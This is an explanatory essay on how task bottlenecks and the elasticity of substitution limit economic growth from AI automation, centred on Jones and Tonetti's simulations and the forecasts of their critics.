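As σ approaches zero, the gain disappears, as it does when managers speed up a non-constraint in Goldratt's factory. When σ is one, the gain is infinite, however small the automated task is. Jones and Tonetti call their tasks weak links in Kremer's sense, but Kremer multiplies the qualities of tasks, which corresponds to a σ of one. Gains in his model stay finite because quality cannot rise above 100%.

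### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds the output of every other task fixed, so the people whose work AI has taken over add nothing elsewhere. In Baumol's economy, the gain comes entirely from moving those people to other tasks. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, how much the remaining tasks limit growth depends on two things, σ and the speed of this reallocation.

Reallocating workers can greatly increase the gain in output. Suppose AI takes over half of all labour and everyone it replaces moves to the remaining human tasks, doing them as well as the people already there. The labour in those tasks doubles, while the tasks that machines already did stay as they were. At a σ of 0.3, output then rises by about 48%, compared with 19% if nobody moves. At 0.5, it doubles instead of rising by half. These are upper estimates, because a displaced accountant would not immediately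 be as good an electrician as an experienced one. For software, letting all the freed labour and capital move raises the gain at 0.5 from about 2% to 4%, which is still small.

Other tasks may also improve in their own right. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's growth model for spreading innovation across all tasks, even though inventors would have strong reasons to focus on the bottlenecks. The formula for infinite automation allows no improvement in the bottlenecks at all. It is useful for rebutting the claim that infinite software would mean infinite output, but it is a poor forecast of what an economy would do with such software.

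### Estimating the elasticity

Nobody has measured σ directly for all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Firms can respond to higher wages by giving machines tasks that people used to do, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than tasks are, so the estimates for capital and labour set an upper limit on σ. The mean estimate in one literature review is 0.3, and the estimates in two individual studies are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

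Jones and Tonetti choose an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. They had used 0.5 in their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*. That change alone cuts the gain from automating half of all labour from 50% to 19%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between code and later human effort, which is close to 0.3. But their estimate applies to software development, and customers may be able to switch between products more easily than a software team can do without review.

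The history of computing gives more direct support for a σ below one. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing power has become far cheaper. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of business spending should have grown. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American private-business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if computing is worth little without other inputs.

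The earlier rise shows that the share depends on more than σ. Spending on computers goes up when businesses find new tasks for them, but if σ is below one, the share goes down as existing computing gets cheaper. Since 2000 the second effect has been larger. AI could reverse that for a time by giving computers many more tasks, even if those tasks remain complements to everything else.

The table sets out the assumptions that lead the theories to different answers.

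| Theory | Effect of improving one task | Does freed labour move? | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldratt | None, unless the task is the constraint | No | The slowest stage |
| Baumol | Raises output, but by less each time | Yes, to the slow activity | Productivity in the slow activity |
| Kremer | Raises value, and by more if the other tasks go well | The basic model does not cover this | The quality of the other tasks, and a ceiling of 100% on each |
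| Gans and Goldfarb | Raises value, and gives the worker time to do the other tasks better | Yes, within the same job | The tasks that remain with the worker |
| Jones and Tonetti's formula | Raises output by an amount that depends on s and σ | No | The fixed output of all other tasks |

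## Bottlenecks in forecasts of AI-driven growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth may depend less on what AI does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They combine Baumol's cost disease with automation, and in one of their simulations machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People end up with almost no tasks, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they keep are essential and expensive.

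If machines can instead make all goods, including more machines, growth keeps speeding up as technology improves. If they can also do all the research, output can become infinite in a finite time. For example, if doubling the stock of ideas quadruples the rate at which new ones arrive, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five and the one after that two and a half, so infinitely many doublings take only 20 years in total.

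The result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the equations stopped it, since no real economy would produce infinite output. Good ideas might become harder to find, even with AI searching for them. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where a better fisherman does not change what is in the pond. Physical laws might also limit progress on an essential task, such as generating power. Power plants have improved only modestly since the Second World War, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become, while computers have become about 100 billion times as fast.

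### The Jones and Tonetti simulations

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how quickly all this could happen. Their simulations run in a loop:

1. Firms give a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people.
2. Machines then improve at the task faster than people did, so total output rises.
3. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces new ideas.
4. The ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines become the cheaper choice for further tasks.

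Each idea makes the next one harder to find, but growing research budgets can make up for that. Weak links slow the loop at the second step, because improving a task that machines already do well adds little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their machines kept improving at the historical rate, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

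To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in various years. It estimated that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an early version of the paper, they called this use of ChatGPT the key ["weak link"] in the results, which do depend heavily on its estimates. They find that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

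They simulate two futures, both with σ at 0.3. If AI continues past patterns, income per person in 2060 is about 15% higher than it would be if growth stayed at its present rate. That figure comes from slides Charles Jones presented in May 2026. It was 19% in the January version of the paper and 13% in the March version.

In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the May slides, and income is then about three times its trend level. In the March version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

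Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which is roughly

Φ = (h + x / (1 − σ)) / g

Here h is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate, 3% including population growth. If Φ is above one, growth explodes even if people always keep a tiny, shrinking share of the tasks. The table applies the formula to the automation rates in the two simulations and to three values of σ.

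| Remaining tasks automated each year | Φ if σ = 0.2 | Φ if σ = 0.3 | Φ if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (past patterns) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4% (like computing) | 1.83 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

If past patterns continue and σ is 0.3, the economy falls just short of explosive growth. The growth rate would rise extremely slowly toward 19% a year.

If a fixed share of essential tasks always needs people, growth eventually slows. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and can never do the other 5%. With σ at 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level, and moving all workers into the other 5% would raise it further. After these one-time gains, better machines add nothing, and output per person can grow only as fast as people improve at the other 5%. If they improve by 0.5% a year, output per person grows at a quarter of today's pace.

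This limit could go unnoticed for a long time. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of past patterns, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether 3% of tasks always need people or none do.

### How fast machines take over tasks

In July 2026 McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, forecast growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's computing scenario. The disagreement is mostly about robots. McCluskey expects general-purpose robots to work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and calculates that Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which McCluskey considers too early to show much effect from AI systems that can apply what they learn in one task to another.

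McCluskey's main evidence is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and similar trends on other tests of cognitive work. The argument is weakest where it extends those trends to physical work. McCluskey argues that robots' software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, whose development has taken more than 20 years since a 2005 race run by DARPA, an American defence research agency.

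Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, suggests that physical work will lag because seeing and moving in real time take far more computation than reasoning does. Bara's illustration assumes that they take ten million times as much and that computing power grows by 22% a year. Under these assumptions, machines can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years but the physical work only after 92. The 92-year figure is very sensitive to the growth rate and would fall to 27 years if computing power doubled every year. The example also leaves out improvements in the efficiency of robots' software.

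### Whether the past is a guide

McCluskey attributes the slow growth in Jones's forecast almost entirely to a low σ, which McCluskey gives as 0.2, rather than to the rate of automation. The formula for Φ suggests otherwise, since raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 4% has a larger effect than raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5. This helps McCluskey's forecast, which relies on faster automation.

McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. That goes too far, because a low σ makes any scarce input a serious problem, and McCluskey expects energy to limit growth after 2030. But robots could build power stations much faster than a country can raise and train more people, so an energy bottleneck would probably allow faster growth than a labour bottleneck.

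Coey doubts the equation for ideas because Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to data from decades before today's AI existed. AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, so the same research budget would produce more ideas. Firms could also invest in AI as a growing stock of digital workers, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that is especially good at improving AI. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

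American income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, despite the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might do no more than that for a while. Conversable Economist therefore expects modest effects for a decade or two. The record is good evidence that one more powerful tool won't cause explosive growth, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that can do every task, because no earlier technology came close to that.

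Jones and Tonetti partly answer the critics with their computing simulation, which they regard as an extreme case. Even in that simulation, which starts in 2020, weak links delay the explosion for about 40 years.

### Working around a missing task

Firms sometimes get rid of a task instead of automating it. Digital cameras, for example, made developing film unnecessary. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks but allows new ways of doing each one. Tilling soil is the same task in the model whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a tractor guided by GPS. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new products could bring new tasks, and report that it made many of the same predictions.

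Their data cannot show how often firms escape a bottleneck by dropping a task. In the instructions they publish for the motor industry, they told ChatGPT to list only tasks that were part of production in 1950 and still are today, so a task that carmakers had eliminated since 1950 would not appear. If inventors focus on bottlenecks, as Coey expects, they will look for ways to avoid difficult tasks as well as to automate them.

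### Which tasks growth needs

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that AI may not take over for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal, and playing professional sport. McCluskey replies that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth depends on.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes a similar distinction precise. Work is a bottleneck when output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. All other work is supplementary. Suppose an economy's output is its factory goods plus its concerts. Output can grow forever with the same number of concerts, and an extra concert never becomes more valuable, so concerts are supplementary. If every factory sale needed a human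 lawyer's signature, legal work would be a bottleneck.

Restrepo studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power grows, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Restrepo finds that wages then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, while labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Fortune (2026) reports that much of today's work might never be automated because automating it would not be worth the computing power.

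This result holds only if computers can do every bottleneck task. Bara shows that if there is one essential physical task they cannot do, people keep doing it, and under some assumptions workers keep a fixed share of income however much computing power there is.

GDP growth also depends on what people want to buy. McCluskey is interested in the tasks needed to expand "Elon Musk's empire", but GDP covers everything that people pay for. If people insist on human teachers and carers, Baumol's cost disease could keep GDP growth slow even if robot factories were expanding by 30% a year.

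### Bottlenecks in AI research

The loop between ideas and automation could be fastest in AI research, where better AI helps to build better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing complex code for serving models.

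If a project needs both kinds of work, these success rates do not translate directly into faster research.

Even with perfect coding agents, researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or answering users. Coding agents also need computing power, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers use $23,000 worth of agents a day. A company with a fixed number of chips may have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

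Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones, which uses cost shares to study research and suggests that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research and development. As an invented example, suppose that human work makes up half the cost of AI research and computing power the other half, and that AI makes the human half infinitely productive while computing power stays the same. Under the formula for infinite automation, research output rises by 35% if σ is 0.3 and doubles if σ is 0.5.

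Computing power is an unusual constraint because AI research can find ways to use it more efficiently. If researchers find a way to run an experiment on half as many chips, they can run twice as many experiments without buying more chips. Those extra experiments could lead to further savings, and this loop could keep accelerating if each round of savings made the next come sooner. It would slow down if the difficulty of finding savings grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

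### Mathematics and the laboratory

In mathematics, AI can write a proof and software can check it, with no need for experiments. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a proof checker, as Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). People still have to choose problems and make sure the formal statement means what they intended, but they no longer have to check every step.

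Laboratory science can be slow because cells take time to grow and doctors testing a drug have to wait to see whether patients recover. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 British and American scientists, in which about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and 25% said it had shrunk. In AI research, computers can run and score experiments automatically, but large experiments take a lot of time and chips.

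In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also from November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. AI research needs costly experiments, which is a reason to doubt that it will advance as suddenly as mathematics did. But in Jones and Tonetti's past-patterns simulation, people still do essential work at the end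 of the century, long after Erdil's median date.

### Why harms could come before benefits

Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Jones argues that large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, whereas damage to a single link can cause serious harm immediately. For example, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab well before AI had made the economy much richer.

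When production depends on weak links, losing output in one sector can matter far more than gaining it. With σ at 0.3, infinite software would raise total output by only 0.9%, but cutting software output by 90% would reduce total output by about half if nothing else could adjust. In practice, people would rush to repair the damage, so the total loss would depend on how long that took. Jones thinks it is easy to justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, about a third of 1% of American GDP.
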